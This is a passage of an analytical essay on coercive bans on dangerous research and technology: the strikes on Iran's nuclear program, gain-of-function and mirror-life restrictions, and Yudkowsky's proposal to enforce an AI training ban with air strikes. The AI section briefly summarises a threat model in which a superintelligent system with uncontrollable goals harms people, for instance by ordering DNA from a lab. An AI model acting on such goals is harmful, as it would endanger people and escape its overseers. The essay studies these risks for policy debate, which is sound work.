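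Over twelve days, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants. American agencies disagreed about how long this would delay Iran's nuclear program. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. The CIA's director said that key sites would take years to rebuild, and in July the Pentagon's spokesman estimated a delay of one to two years.

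The inspectors' main worry is uranium that the bombs may not have destroyed. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, when the bombing began. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the Agency could no longer establish how much remained or where it was. Experts quoted in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) thought Iran might still have enough for up to ten bombs after further processing.

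The bombing also stopped the Agency from visiting a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the bombing started the next morning, on the day of the planned visit. In November 2026 the Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

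The first campaign did not satisfy the attackers either, and on 28 February 2026 they began a second war. *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) lists keeping Iran from ever having a nuclear weapon among President Trump's aims. A preliminary peace deal in June did not hold. In July, American intelligence agencies judged that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (*US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position*, 2026). By September, Trump was repeatedly threatening to hit another site, Pickaxe Mountain.

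Iran has not tested a bomb, and its enrichment plants were central to its nuclear program, so the strikes may have set the program back by years. But outsiders now know much less about what is left. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on 19 November that the IAEA had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter, and that Iran had not let it into any of the bombed sites since June 2025.

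## Biologists who asked for bans and enforced limits

The biologists who have campaigned against dangerous research since 2011 have sought coercion through law, money and censorship, not military force. They wanted journals to withhold results, governments to stop funding certain experiments, and companies that make DNA to check their customers. We can learn little about ultimatums from these cases, because refusing a grant cannot start a war and a virologist who loses one can look for another. But the campaigners wanted something firmer than voluntary agreement to keep a dangerous technology out of the world, and their colleagues could reward or punish them for saying so.

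Existing law gave them little help. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing germ weapons, but it has no inspectors, and it does not stop a scientist from making a virus more dangerous in order to study it.

### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from one person to another. In 2011 two teams reported that they had made versions that could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could develop this ability in nature and what health officials should look for if it did. Critics thought the experiments should never have taken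 place. Research that gives a pathogen a new ability, as these experiments did, is called gain-of-function research.

In December 2011, as *Science* and *Nature* were preparing to publish the papers, the US government asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service, called the request unprecedented. The request followed advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts who feared that terrorists could use the information. The journals agreed in principle, provided that the government found a way to give the full text to scientists who needed it. Flu researchers also announced a voluntary two-month pause in such experiments, which they eventually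 extended to a year.

The board changed its mind on 30 March 2012, after reading revised papers and hearing from both teams. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full but only 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). Kawaoka had stressed that his virus did not kill ferrets, and he told Scientific American that new data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild had clarified the threat (*Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*). Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the board, was reportedly "disappointed." Another member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that NIH had arranged the meeting to produce the result it wanted.

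The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export license to send his paper to an American journal, under European rules meant to stop the spread of weapons. He applied under protest and got the license. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court threw out that ruling in 2015.

The attempt at censorship failed mainly because it came too late. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and many scientists had seen the manuscripts. The US government had funded the research without conditions on publishing it, and never worked out how to share the details with only some scientists. Neither Fouchier nor Kawaoka lost his laboratory. The dispute led the government to write new rules in February 2013 for research on H5N1 and other dangerous pathogens (Yandell, "Regulating Dangerous Research," *The Scientist*).

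### Lipsitch and the funding pause

The most persistent critic of these experiments was Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, published in May 2014, Lipsitch and Galvani appealed to the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical experiments that judges set out after the trial of Nazi doctors. The code allows an experiment that endangers human life only if it promises humanitarian benefits. They argued that safer research could provide the benefits that virologists claimed for the flu work.

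Laboratory accidents soon helped their case. That summer the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) admitted that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and had shipped flu samples contaminated with H5N1. NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group (2014) said that incidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories. Lipsitch had organized the group, which had 18 members at its launch, according to CIDRAP's *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens*. The group wanted scientists to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible estimate of the risks and benefits. Virologists who thought the existing rules were adequate quickly formed a rival group, Scientists for Science.

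In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, though NIH later exempted ten. The accidents probably did more to cause the pause than the working group's statement, but the statement gave officials a specific category of research to pause.

That December Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, published an estimate that one laboratory working for one year on such a flu virus had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidentally starting a pandemic. A severe pandemic could kill as many as 1.4 billion people, so the highest estimates imply 1.4 million expected deaths for each year of work in a single laboratory. Fouchier replied that his laboratory should expect such an accident less than once in 33 billion years.

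The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Lipsitch and Inglesby started from accident rates across many laboratories, while Fouchier multiplied the effects of the precautions in his own, such as vaccinated staff, protective equipment and quarantine. His method assumes that precautions fail independently, so his figure is too optimistic if one mistake, or one careless employee, can defeat several at once. But a well-run laboratory may be much safer than the average that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. As in the 1940s debate over preventive war, the decision depended on a small probability that nobody could measure, and each side's estimate supported the policy it already preferred.

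The government ended the pause in December 2017 and set up a committee to review risky proposals before it funded them. Lipsitch called this a small step forward. In 2019 journalists learned that the committee had approved new work by Fouchier and Kawaoka without announcing it. Lipsitch and Inglesby protested in the *Washington Post* that the public could not know who had made the decision or why.

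By then Lipsitch had lost most of the policy argument, but he kept his Harvard chair, and in 2021 the CDC made him the first director for science of its new center for forecasting outbreaks. Members of the NSABB had less security. In July 2014, no later than three days after the date on the working group's statement, NIH let eleven of the board's 23 members go and described this as ordinary turnover.

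### After COVID-19

The pandemic gave critics of gain-of-function research more powerful allies, including some they had not sought. Scientists disagreed about whether the virus had reached people from animals or from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where it was first detected. The NIH had funded research on bat coronaviruses there. In May 2021 Lipsitch and 17 other scientists, including the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, wrote in *Science* that investigators should take both possibilities seriously. Lipsitch had made his case against the flu experiments six years before the pandemic, so it didn't depend on the answer. But many politicians now cared about laboratory accidents because they believed one had caused COVID-19.

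In May 2024 the Biden administration brought a wider range of experiments under special review. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed the change to the pandemic and to concern about the Wuhan research, and noted that the rules were narrower than a 2023 proposal. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) in The New York Times, Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus but was disappointed that the government would still not publish details of the research it reviewed. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who had warned against impeding useful virus research, was also largely positive.

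The new rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace them within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In the order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), he accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), said that laboratory incidents had likely caused COVID-19. The trade publication Fierce Biotech called that theory unsupported in its headline, *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*. In June, a World Health Organization expert group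 reported that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory origin.

Lipsitch supported the order cautiously, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts worried that its vague wording would stop research that carried little risk. WBHM's *Trump restricts funding for 'gain-of-function' research* reported that Richard Ebright, a Rutgers microbiologist who believes the pandemic began in a laboratory, wanted funding restricted. But the 120 days passed without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers, briefly advised NIH on the drafts as a contractor until the agency let him go in August. He told the magazine Reason (2025) that the delay was "very disappointing."

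The United States Government (2026) released the replacement on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late, and it was stricter than any earlier rules. It bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research," defined by seven outcomes, including making an organism spread more easily, helping it to resist immunity or treatment, and reviving an extinct one. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose all current federal funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Institutions must also accept that compliance is a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government.

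| Rules | Research covered | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | New funding for work that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | NIH, which could grant exceptions |
| 2017 framework | Work likely to produce a strengthened pandemic pathogen | Funding agency, advised by a committee whose members were not public |
| 2024 policy | A wider range of pathogens and experiments | Universities and funding agencies, with federal review of the riskiest work |
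| 2026 policy | Any pathogen or toxin, if the work could have one of seven outcomes | Banned outright, or reviewed by one independent board with public members |

The policy in the last row includes two things Lipsitch had wanted for years: a single board, separate from the agencies that fund the research, to review doubtful proposals, and a requirement that the board publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations. But the line between banned and doubtful research is unclear. An experiment with a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes is banned, while one that "could potentially" have such an outcome goes to the board. Both definitions also require that the work could seriously harm society, and a footnote says that possible medical benefits should be weighed against that harm. Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, said the possible ways to apply the policy "range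 from too permissive to too restrictive," according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

Gronvall, who had welcomed much of the 2024 policy, thought this one was meant to frighten scientists away from all research on infectious disease. She pointed out that researchers do experiments because they often cannot predict the results. This matters because the policy can punish a scientist for failing to recognize a dangerous result that nobody expected. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) said that closing down the listed categories of research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, welcomed the first explicit prohibition.

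Most of the people affected by the change so far had no part in the dispute. NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, and about half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so few people expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. Others studied human antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. These details come from a *Science* news story that the Chinese site 虎嗅网 published in translation as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The projects will stay suspended until agencies have issued their own guidance and the new review system exists, according to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. The policy gave agencies 120 days, until the second half of November 2026, to issue most of that guidance, and gave universities until January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

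The dispute over COVID-19 came too late to explain the 2014 pause, but it does explain why two administrations returned to the subject, and probably why the second went so far. The ban on federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern" reflects suspicion of China more than anything the Cambridge Working Group had asked for. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that some members of Congress were still arguing about the origin of the virus when the policy came out. Lipsitch and his allies had prepared the ground by arguing for independent review long before politicians wanted it, but they did not control what the politicians added.

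The policy also does not cover most privately funded research. According to its first footnote, stopping all such work would take an act of Congress.

### Esvelt and the virus hunters

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first became known for raising concerns about his own invention. In 2014 he and colleagues described how to build a gene drive, a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an organism's descendants and so can spread through a wild population. A gene drive might eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria, but it might also be hard to reverse once released. They published the idea and asked for public discussion before building one. Two years later a committee of the US National Academies recommended testing gene drives in stages, with a chance to stop at each stage.

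Esvelt later sought limits on other people's research. "Delay, Detect, Defend," his 2022 paper published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to start a pandemic. To delay this, he wanted a "pandemic test-ban treaty," modeled on the nuclear ones, that would forbid the laboratory experiments that identify which viruses could cause a pandemic. He also wanted every seller of made-to-order DNA to screen its orders, and laboratories to be liable for the catastrophes they caused. The rest of the paper covered defenses such as constant genetic monitoring for new threats, better protective equipment for essential workers, and lamps that kill germs in the air.

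Esvelt mainly opposed virus hunting, in which scientists collect unknown viruses from wild animals and test which of them could infect people. In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) announced DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million virus-hunting program that was expected to find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses. Esvelt argued that publishing a list of the most dangerous ones would greatly help terrorists, because companies can make DNA from a published sequence. He thought the list would do much less for public health, since nobody can test whether a vaccine protects people against a virus that has not yet infected anyone.

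Defenders of virus hunting replied that people are already in contact with these viruses, and that knowing them helps doctors recognize an outbreak early. USAID's previous program, PREDICT, had found more than 900 new viruses and trained laboratory workers in about 30 countries, and the training was useful whether or not anyone could predict a pandemic. Some virologists opposed the hunting for a different reason. In 2018 Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued in *Nature* that nobody could tell from a catalog of animal viruses which would cause the next pandemic, and that the money should go to monitoring people. If they were right, the catalog would waste money but would also be of little use to a terrorist. Esvelt's fear is justified only if the tests are good enough to identify a dangerous virus but not good enough to help much in preventing its spread. That is possible,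 but the slogan against virus hunting suggests a broader claim.

Other critics doubted the prediction about tens of thousands of people. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that making a biological weapon depends on hands-on experience and a well-run organization, which written instructions can't replace. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its biological weapons failed. Esvelt expected these barriers to fall as equipment improved, and past failures can't show how fast that will happen.

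Esvelt presented his case to a US Senate subcommittee in August 2022, alongside Ebright. The journalist David Willman reported in the *BMJ* that USAID quietly ended DEEP VZN the following year, after White House officials and members of Congress had questioned its safety. Esvelt's argument was part of the background to those questions, but Republican senators were also suspicious because EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had worked on PREDICT, had passed NIH money to the Wuhan laboratory. In January 2025 the government barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, from federal funding for five years. The Trump administration then closed USAID itself, so DEEP VZN would probably have ended anyway. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 therefore did more damage to the virus hunters than Esvelt's advocacy did.

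He has had less success with DNA orders. Many large suppliers already screened their customers voluntarily. In 2024 Esvelt's group reported an FBI-approved experiment in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus. That year the Biden administration told federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen. Trump's order of May 2025 called for a revised version within 90 days, and that deadline also passed. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research does not cover DNA orders. Screening has the fewest opponents among biologists of any of these measures because it stops almost nobody's legitimate work, so the delay is due more to neglect than to resistance.

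Esvelt's reputation survived the quarrel over virus hunting. In December 2024 he co-wrote a much more widely accepted call for a ban.

### Thirty-eight scientists against mirror life

Many of the molecules of life could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like gloves, but living things build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would do the reverse. Nobody has made one, and experts estimate that it will take another 10 to 30 years (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Scientists warned against trying as early as 1992, but American, European and Chinese agencies later funded projects aimed at mirror life, some as recently as 2019.

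*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., *Science*, 2024) argued that nobody should build mirror bacteria. Its 38 authors included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, as well as Esvelt, Inglesby and Relman. Some had long hoped to create such bacteria. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had held an American grant for research toward a mirror cell but gave up that goal. Most of the group had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

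Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so Adamala and colleagues argued that they would probably respond weakly to mirror bacteria, which could then multiply in people, animals and plants. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check would also have trouble attacking them. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium dependent on a laboratory chemical, but someone could later remove that safeguard, and medicines could never reach every wild ecosystem. The group also found few benefits. Mirror molecules may make long-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce the molecules without mirror bacteria.

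They asked that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria "not be permitted," that funders refuse to support it, and that governments consider additional laws and a system for monitoring purchases of certain ingredients. They also wanted steps to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. They recommended no new restrictions on other research with mirror molecules.

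Two of the warning's authors soon joined three ethicists in asking for a clearer line. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, by Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues, agreed that nobody should make mirror bacteria but called the warning "strong but incomplete." The warning could be read as allowing everything up to the last easy step, or as forbidding anything that might someday help, which in a sense could include all biochemistry. The paper proposed five possible stopping points and suggested that one of them, the creation of a mirror ribosome, the machine that would make mirror proteins, could serve as the prohibited step for now. They chose it partly because a violation would be obvious, much as the 1946 plan for a world atomic monopoly would have made any unauthorized mine a violation in itself.

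Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory had built mirror enzymes and parts of a mirror ribosome, argued more strongly against restrictions in *Nature* in September 2025. According to the blog post *Mirror Life* (2025), his article appeared just before meetings in Manchester and at the US National Academies about where to draw red lines. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a Geneva debate where participants heard that public concern had focused on an organism that might never exist, while current research had real uses in medicine and industry.

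Meanwhile the proposal gained support quickly:

- Several American funders said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life, and the British research agency added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.
- Participants signed an appeal against creating it at a February 2025 conference in California, held fifty years after the Asilomar meeting at which biologists had agreed on limits for genetic engineering.
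- UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025.
- The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that mirror life could, in some scenarios, be a catastrophic threat to humanity, in a brief published by UNU, the United Nations University.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's Mirror Life Policy Working Group is drafting recommendations for governments. Two of its four leaders, Wilmot James of Brown University and Chenli Liu of the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, signed the 2024 warning. Liu's role matters because a ban that China ignored would achieve little. Stalin was already building a bomb when he received the Baruch Plan, but no country is known to have a program to make mirror bacteria. Governments can therefore still agree before any of them has something to give up. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman called this a rare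 opportunity in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (2025).

The first enforced limit was the US policy of July 2026, which denies federal money for creating mirror organisms because a six-word footnote counts it as dangerous gain-of-function research. The footnote doesn't mention mirror ribosomes or mirror genomes, so the question that Devaraj and colleagues raised is still open, and the new board may have to answer it case by case. The mirror-life scientists had made their case without referring to COVID-19, but the dispute over its origin largely produced the policy.

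### Limiting one's own work

Mirror-life researchers who asked for a ban were received much more warmly than Lipsitch had been. John Glass, one of the signers, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a bad idea. Some scientists thought a formal ban was premature, but nobody formed a rival organization to defend creating mirror life.

One explanation is that people trust a warning when the speaker gives something up by making it. Adamala gave up a research goal, so nobody could accuse her of attacking a rival field or of failing to understand the science. Lipsitch asked flu virologists to stop work he did not do himself, and they could answer that he did not know how their laboratories operated. Flu researchers accepted a pause that their own leaders called in 2012 but bitterly opposed the one that the government imposed in 2014.

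Esvelt allows a better comparison because he called for restraint both in his own field and in another. His calls for caution about gene drives, which he had helped to invent, were welcomed, whereas virus hunters strongly resisted his calls to stop their work. But gene drives were also barely in use in 2014, while the virus hunters had staff and contracts to protect. Perhaps the response depends mostly on how much a ban would take away, and from whom. Opposition also appeared in the mirror-life discussion when it moved from bacteria that nobody could make to molecules that chemists were already making, and some of the opponents had signed the original warning.

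Oppenheimer's committee lost the argument in 1949 despite its willingness to limit its own work, because Truman and the Air Force wanted the hydrogen bomb. No government or company is known to want mirror bacteria, so refusing to make them has been politically easy.

That may change if mirror molecules become valuable drugs, because a company might want a mirror ribosome to manufacture them cheaply. A ban would also have to work against people who never agreed to it. One reply to Devaraj and colleagues, in *Issues in Science and Technology*'s "A Firebreak for Mirror Life", pointed out that any system of rules must allow for violations. Governments can limit the damage from violations involving other dangerous technologies, but they might have no way to limit the damage from a self-spreading mirror organism.

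## Eliezer Yudkowsky and air strikes on data centers

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in Time magazine that governments ban the training of the most powerful AI systems everywhere and be willing to use air strikes to destroy a data center that violated the ban. He thinks a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, could fail if a single group defied it, just as a ban on mirror bacteria could fail if one laboratory defied it and the bacteria escaped.

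Yudkowsky, born in 1979, left school early and taught himself. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which spent most of its first two decades looking for mathematical ways to make a very intelligent machine safe. He expected little from governments. He told people who hoped policy would solve the problem to get a ban on gain-of-function research first, because that was easier. On 1 April 2022 he published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity." *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that humanity would not solve the problem of controlling AI, "or even try very hard."

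MIRI's researchers expect AI to pass human ability soon after reaching it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one. The researchers think a superintelligent system would very likely pursue goals, and that its makers could not reliably choose them. Developers run a fairly short program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system behaves as they want, and they only partly understand those numbers. A system with the wrong goals would have no reason to spare people who got in its way. In Time, Yudkowsky suggested that it might begin by emailing DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he thought the first failure with superintelligence would leave nobody alive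 to learn from it.

Yudkowsky expects AI to cause human extinction, and few AI researchers are as sure of this as he is. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has said he would advise governments to assume a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years, but that he personally thinks the risk is above 50 percent.

### What he asked for in Time

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little. Time gave him one day to write an article, which it published on 29 March. He made these demands:

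- Governments should ban new large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for themselves or their armed forces.
- They should shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training. The cap should fall as training methods become more efficient.
- They should track every GPU sold and make agreements to stop the banned work from moving to another country.
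- If intelligence agencies found a country outside the agreement building a cluster, governments should fear a war less than a violation, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."
- Allied nuclear powers should say openly that they would run some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

He might have allowed one exception for AI that worked only on biology and never learned to talk or plan, but he would have dropped it if it complicated matters. He did not expect governments to accept any of this. Two days later he wrote that he expected everyone to die and had spent twenty years trying to create better options than this last resort.

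### Lawful force

Some readers described the article as a call for violence. Yudkowsky answered on 30 March that all law rests on force, because people who defy a law go to jail and may be shot if they try to escape. He added that an effective treaty might require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He thought a writer who wanted such a treaty should admit this, and he distinguished lawful force from private force.

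His text supports his position that he did not call for private violence. He addressed his demands to governments, and the only attack he proposed was by states on a data center outside an agreement. He didn't specify who should carry out the closing slogan, "Shut it all down," but the paragraphs before it are about training limits, diplomacy and policymakers.

The comparison with ordinary treaties is weaker. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people who worry about AI, discussed the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. One pointed out that Yudkowsky wanted to attack countries "whether or not they sign up to the treaty," which is not how treaties work. Another replied that a country flagrantly making germ weapons outside the Biological Weapons Convention would also expect retaliation, possibly military. The history of nuclear weapons gives that reply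 little support. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no coalition bombed them for building nuclear weapons.

On 31 March Yudkowsky acknowledged that most agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and called an alliance that would strike non-members "extraordinary." He cited Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak as a precedent and argued that Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. That raid is a doubtful model, since Iraq responded with a larger secret program. A forum member added that neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons when Israel bombed them, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the alliance to strike even a country that threatened nuclear retaliation.

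Yudkowsky's proposal was, as he says, a call for state action, but it asked states to do something they have rarely done. It would work more like an ultimatum from a group of great powers to other countries than like a treaty.

### The threat and its arithmetic

Russell aimed his ultimatum at one rival, but Yudkowsky's would also bind the countries that issued it. They would have to close their own clusters first or at the same time, and he wanted China to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. In this respect his plan was fairer than Baruch's, under which the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a survey while the United States still had its bombs.

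Yudkowsky spelled out the threat three years later in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He imagined North Korea stealing chips and building an unmonitored data center, and wrote that diplomats should tell it to shut the center down or see it destroyed with conventional weapons. He wanted the warning to be blunt because he believes Hitler in 1939 and Saddam Hussein in 1990 went to war partly because they misread diplomatic language. Kennan had worried about the opposite danger in 1947, that a government might be unable to give in to a public threat even when it wanted to. Anyone issuing a real ultimatum would have to guard against both dangers.

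Yudkowsky doubted that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because it would know the consequences. Perry and Carter had reasoned similarly about a missile in 2006. Perry later expected a conventional attack on South Korea, a possibility Yudkowsky left out of his example.

Yudkowsky accepts more responsibility for a threat than Russell's defenders did. Perkins thought it mattered morally that Russell expected the Soviets to yield. Yudkowsky wrote that making a threat without having to carry it out is "not very morally distinct" from carrying it out, which is closer to Lackey's view. Yudkowsky also granted that the number of people who actually die matters to some degree.

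The case for Yudkowsky's proposal again depends on whether qL is greater than W, where W is the expected harm from a strike, L is the death of about 8 billion people, and q is the chance of that if nobody acts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people. If a strike has a one-in-ten chance of starting that war, W is 200 million deaths, and striking is better if q is above 2.5 percent. If a strike is certain to start the war, q has to be above 25 percent.

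One forum critic called the plan "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the risk of AI catastrophe below 20 percent. These figures support that judgment if war is certain, but not if its chance is one in ten. The critic was thinking of repeated attacks on data centers in China, which would carry a far higher risk of nuclear war than a raid on a small country. Disagreements about Yudkowsky's proposal may therefore be as much about the target as about AI.

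A strike must also remove the danger, and destroying one data center does not do that if training continues in others. Yudkowsky made this point about private violence in 2026, writing that if one company closed, others would buy its chips, and that stopping 5 percent of AI research would only delay extinction slightly. By the same reasoning, a government's air strike makes sense on his premises only after nearly every country that can build large clusters has stopped. Although readers remembered the strike, his article was mostly about the ban, and he described the strike as a way to protect a ban that was already working.

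### Laughter at the White House

On 30 March 2023, a day after the article appeared, Fox News reporter Peter Doocy raised it with President Biden's press secretary. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he cited Yudkowsky's prediction that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die," attributing it to an expert from MIRI, and asked if she agreed that this did not sound good. People laughed, including Jean-Pierre. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. She replied that the administration had a comprehensive process in place and was taking the subject seriously. Neither of them mentioned air strikes.

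That April, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a frequent critic of such predictions, told Yudkowsky on Twitter that people became depressed reading him and that others might become violent.

Some people who shared Yudkowsky's concern were also dismayed. One forum member expected the proposal to fail and the movement to lose credibility, making it harder to work with people sympathetic to AI safety who still wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another feared a "boy who cried wolf" effect if AI advanced for a few years and nothing terrible happened. A third argued that someone who knows most experts think the risk is much lower should be careful about urging extreme action, though he granted that governments would also hear from those experts.

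Others thought the article might help. One argued that extreme demands can increase support for a movement's moderates, which researchers call a radical flank effect. Another forum member sent the article to four friends outside the movement. She summarized the reactions of two, who both wanted precautions, although one found the article overwrought. Four friends are too few to settle the question, but they were not committed to either side.

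Over the next few years people quoted Yudkowsky as wanting to "bomb" or even "nuke" data centers. He calls these quotations fabricated. The "nuke" version is false, because he had proposed conventional missiles and supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. But he had accepted some risk that the other side would use nuclear weapons, so critics could fairly say he was prepared to risk nuclear war. "Bombing data centers" is a reasonable description of an air strike, but it leaves out that a ban, and a refusal to comply with it, would have to come first. Headline writers had dropped Russell's conditions in the same way in 1948.

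Yudkowsky's public career continued after the article. In September 2023 Time included him in its first list of the hundred most influential people in AI. He had no government post or security clearance to lose, and MIRI, the institute he chaired, moved toward his position. Its new chief executive announced in January 2024 that the institute would put more effort into policy and public communication.

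### The book and the draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They repeated the demand for a worldwide ban and suggested that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. According to MIRI's *New Report*, the book was a New York Times bestseller. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists admirers as different as the television host Whoopi Goldberg, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress.

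Reviewers disagreed about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson admitted that he had not seen as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares and told readers to start by reading the book. New Scientist's reviewer rejected its conclusion, and Kraus thought the case for doom depended on three unsettled questions. The book sold many copies, so its argument reached people, but it may not have convinced them.

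That November MIRI's technical governance team published a detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit AI training and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outside analysts think GPT-4 needed. People could keep using existing AI. Any cluster of more than sixteen leading chips would have to be in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor. A large cluster anywhere else would break the rules whatever its purpose, as an unauthorized uranium mine would have under the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

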